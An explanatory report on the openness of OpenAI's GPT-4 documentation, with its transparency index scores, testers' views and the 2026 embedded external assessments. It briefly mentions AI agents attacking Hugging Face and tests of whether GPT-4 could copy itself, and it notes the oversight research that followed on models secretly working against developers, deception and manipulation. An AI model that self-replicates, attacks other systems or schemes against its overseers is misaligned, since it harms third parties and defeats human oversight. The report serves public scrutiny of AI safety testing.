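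That result is weak evidence of job losses. Two or three countries accounted for most of it, and in data running to 2025 it disappeared once the team excluded a 2021 change in the employment survey. An effect would need to be 1.8 to 4.5 times as large as the team's estimate for the data to detect it reliably. Bertamini and colleagues conclude that the index can't establish whether AI is displacing workers. Their test shows why a weak link between an AI indicator and employment is hard to interpret as evidence for or against job losses, although it does not apply directly to the 2023 exposure scores.

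## How outsiders judged the openness of the documents

Eloundou and colleagues explained their ratings of jobs in enough detail for others to criticise and reuse the method. OpenAI was much less open about GPT-4. In the technical report, OpenAI says that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the usual design for language models, and that it learned from public and licensed data before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Citing competition and safety, OpenAI gives no further details about the model's architecture, size, hardware, dataset, training method or the computing power used in training.

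These omissions also make it harder to check the results that OpenAI did publish. Its engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by fitting a formula to the computing power and loss of much smaller models. The prediction was very accurate. But the published chart shows computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 used. They also can't repeat the test, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code.

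### The reaction in March 2023

Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, tweeted that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI". He complained that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune quoted the tweet the day after the release, in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...* (2023).

Schmidt's "nothing" is slightly too strong. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained GPT-4 on part of GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, and had accidentally included portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, in the training data. It mentioned these because they affect whether GPT-4's test scores are fair. Readers still learn very little about what else the model was trained on, so Schmidt's complaint was largely justified.

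Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the main reason for the secrecy was that "it is simply a competitive environment". OpenAI didn't want rivals to copy its work quickly. Sutskever expected safety to become an important reason later, once models could easily do great harm. The technical report gives both reasons without ranking them, but Sutskever's answer suggests competition mattered more in 2023.

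The safety argument also explains some omissions better than others. Details of the architecture and training method could help someone build a similar model, and OpenAI was worried about speeding up the race among developers. Naming the firms that employed its data workers seems less likely to put anyone in danger.

As a compromise, OpenAI planned to show more technical details to third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It also said it was committed to independent auditing. These steps might have improved OpenAI's decisions, but the company did not name the third parties or set a date, and the public would still not have seen the details.

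OpenAI was more candid about the limits of the card. It admits that it cherry-picked the examples and says the card is not comprehensive, so if the card doesn't mention a risk, that is no evidence that GPT-4 is safe in that respect.

### What the transparency index measured

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, October 2023) scored ten AI developers on what they disclosed about their main models. The index has 100 indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the model's size. Of these, 32 cover the resources used to build the model, 33 the model itself, and 35 its distribution and use. A developer gets one point for an indicator if its public information meets the written standard, and none otherwise. The researchers sent each company its scores before publication. All ten replied, and eight contested some of their scores.

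GPT-4 scored 48 out of 100, well above the average of 37. It came third, behind Meta's Llama 2, which scored 54, and BLOOMZ, a model hosted by Hugging Face. Its scores varied widely by subject:

| Subject | GPT-4 | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 100% | 62% |
| Usage policy | 80% | 44% |
| Measures to reduce risks | 60% | 26% |
| Risks | 57% | 24% |
| Data | 20% | 20% |
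| Data labour | 14% | 17% |
| Computing power | 14% | 17% |
| Impact | 14% | 11% |

GPT-4 had the highest score on capabilities and usage policy, and it tied with Llama 2 for the highest on risks and the measures against them. This is a favourable result for the system card, which deals mainly with risks and safeguards. GPT-4's score on data was average, and the average was low. BLOOMZ scored 60% on data and Llama 2 scored 57% on computing power, so disclosing much more was possible. Both models were free to download, so their developers may have had less to lose by explaining how they built them.

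A long document about risks adds little to the data score, because each indicator is worth one point regardless of length. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a report on GPT-4 for the index's May 2024 edition, gives the reason for each score. GPT-4 got two of the ten points on data, both for information in the system card. One was for describing how OpenAI filtered out harmful material. OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to find and remove documents that probably contained inappropriate erotic text.

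OpenAI could describe that filter without saying what else was in the dataset. It got no point for data size, though a rough figure such as "4 trillion tokens" (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads) would have been enough. Stanford CRFM cites the technical report's sentence about competition and safety to explain at least 11 scores of zero, including those for data sources, hardware and carbon emissions.

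The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean a company behaved well. OpenAI got a point for describing its protections for data workers, but a company would also get that point for reporting that it had none. The scores also don't measure whether a company's statements are true or its tests were any good, so a company that described a poor test in full could outscore one that ran a good test and kept the details private.

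Bommasani and colleagues looked at whether outsiders could check some of the companies' work. They found that no developer provided a third-party assessment of its safeguards, or one that outsiders could reproduce. None disclosed which parts of the economy its model affected. Such data would have helped test the predictions in the card's economics section.

### OpenAI's later scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the six companies that had been in all three editions. OpenAI ranked second among them in 2023 and second to last in 2025, while Meta fell from first to last.

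OpenAI's score dropped from 49 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. Some of that drop may reflect changes in the index, since the team had rewritten many of the indicators. The ranking is better evidence, because all six companies faced the same questions in each edition. By 2025 Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed enough to earn all but two of the points OpenAI earned, plus others that OpenAI did not. The two it missed covered rewards for reporting flaws in AI systems and a policy on keeping and deleting data.

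OpenAI was still vague about its data. For two later models, o3 and o4-mini, it said the data came from the public internet, partners, users, and its own trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* did not give OpenAI the point for explaining how it acquired the data.

### What policy researchers and testers thought

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considered whether the system card made OpenAI's commitment to safety more believable. Its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, discusses "costly signals", which are statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, financially or reputationally if it went back on its word. A company might, for example, make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or spend heavily on testing facilities.

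Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used the card as one of their examples. OpenAI spent staff time on it and gave critics a collection of GPT-4's failures to quote. The three thought researchers interested in the model's risks had received the card well, but that it had been less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They blamed the release of ChatGPT four months earlier, which had overshadowed the card and seemed to push competitors into cutting corners. They contrasted that release with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, at the cost of possible revenue.

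Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so this was not an entirely outside view. But their argument is persuasive, since readers can't tell from one careful document how a company will handle its next release. OpenAI also made few promises in the card that it could be caught breaking. For instance, it set no deadline for its planned surveys on economic effects.

GPT-4's testers had seen more of OpenAI's work than most outsiders, and many of those who spoke to Murgia called the safety assessment rigorous. Maarten Sap praised the removal of overt toxicity. He had tried hard to get the model to recommend conversion therapy, but it resisted even when he pretended to be religious or from the American South. These judgements deserve some weight, though each tester saw only part of the programme and OpenAI had paid most of those interviewed.

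Several testers thought that a single round of testing before release was not enough:

- Heather Frase, who also worked at CSET, argued that systems behave differently in real use and called for a public record of incidents.
- Sara Kingsley, a labour economist, wanted companies to advertise harms clearly, "like a nutrition label".
- Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, called for much stronger evaluations before models could act through the internet. OpenAI had just launched plug-ins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services.

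Aviv Ovadya, another tester, was more worried about incentives, arguing in remarks reported by Futurism that companies had little reason to do red teaming, let alone to delay a release to do it properly. Ovadya wanted a more democratic process with a larger and more representative group of people. This would address the narrow background of OpenAI's experts, which the company had admitted in the card was a weakness.

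Nathan Labenz, an outside tester whose company, Waymark, was already an OpenAI customer, described the testing as exciting but also "kind of scary, strange, and confusing" in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*.

### Outside checks in late 2026

OpenAI has since argued more strongly in public for outside testing. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it said that third parties could help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

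On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations whose staff would work inside it:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including problems that the company's own tests may have missed. METR grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself.
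- **Transluce** will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and fix training.

Depending on the project, assessors can see training data, versions of a model saved during training, and records from OpenAI's monitoring systems, which is deeper access than GPT-4's testers had. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, and that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

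The restrictions are still considerable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December and involves only staff OpenAI approves. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce accepts no payment and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which access requests OpenAI declined.

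Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who had led the outside testing of GPT-4 and now leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the assessors would have "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

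Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since the assessors can examine evidence that GPT-4's testers never saw, but OpenAI still decides much of what they can see and publish. The announced projects also concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none covers economic impact or overreliance, the two subjects Mishkin led for GPT-4.

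The assessments are voluntary, but the law now requires some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved, which they can do in a system card. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The California law allows redactions to protect trade secrets or public safety, though developers generally have to explain them. OpenAI gave similar reasons in 2023 for withholding details about GPT-4.
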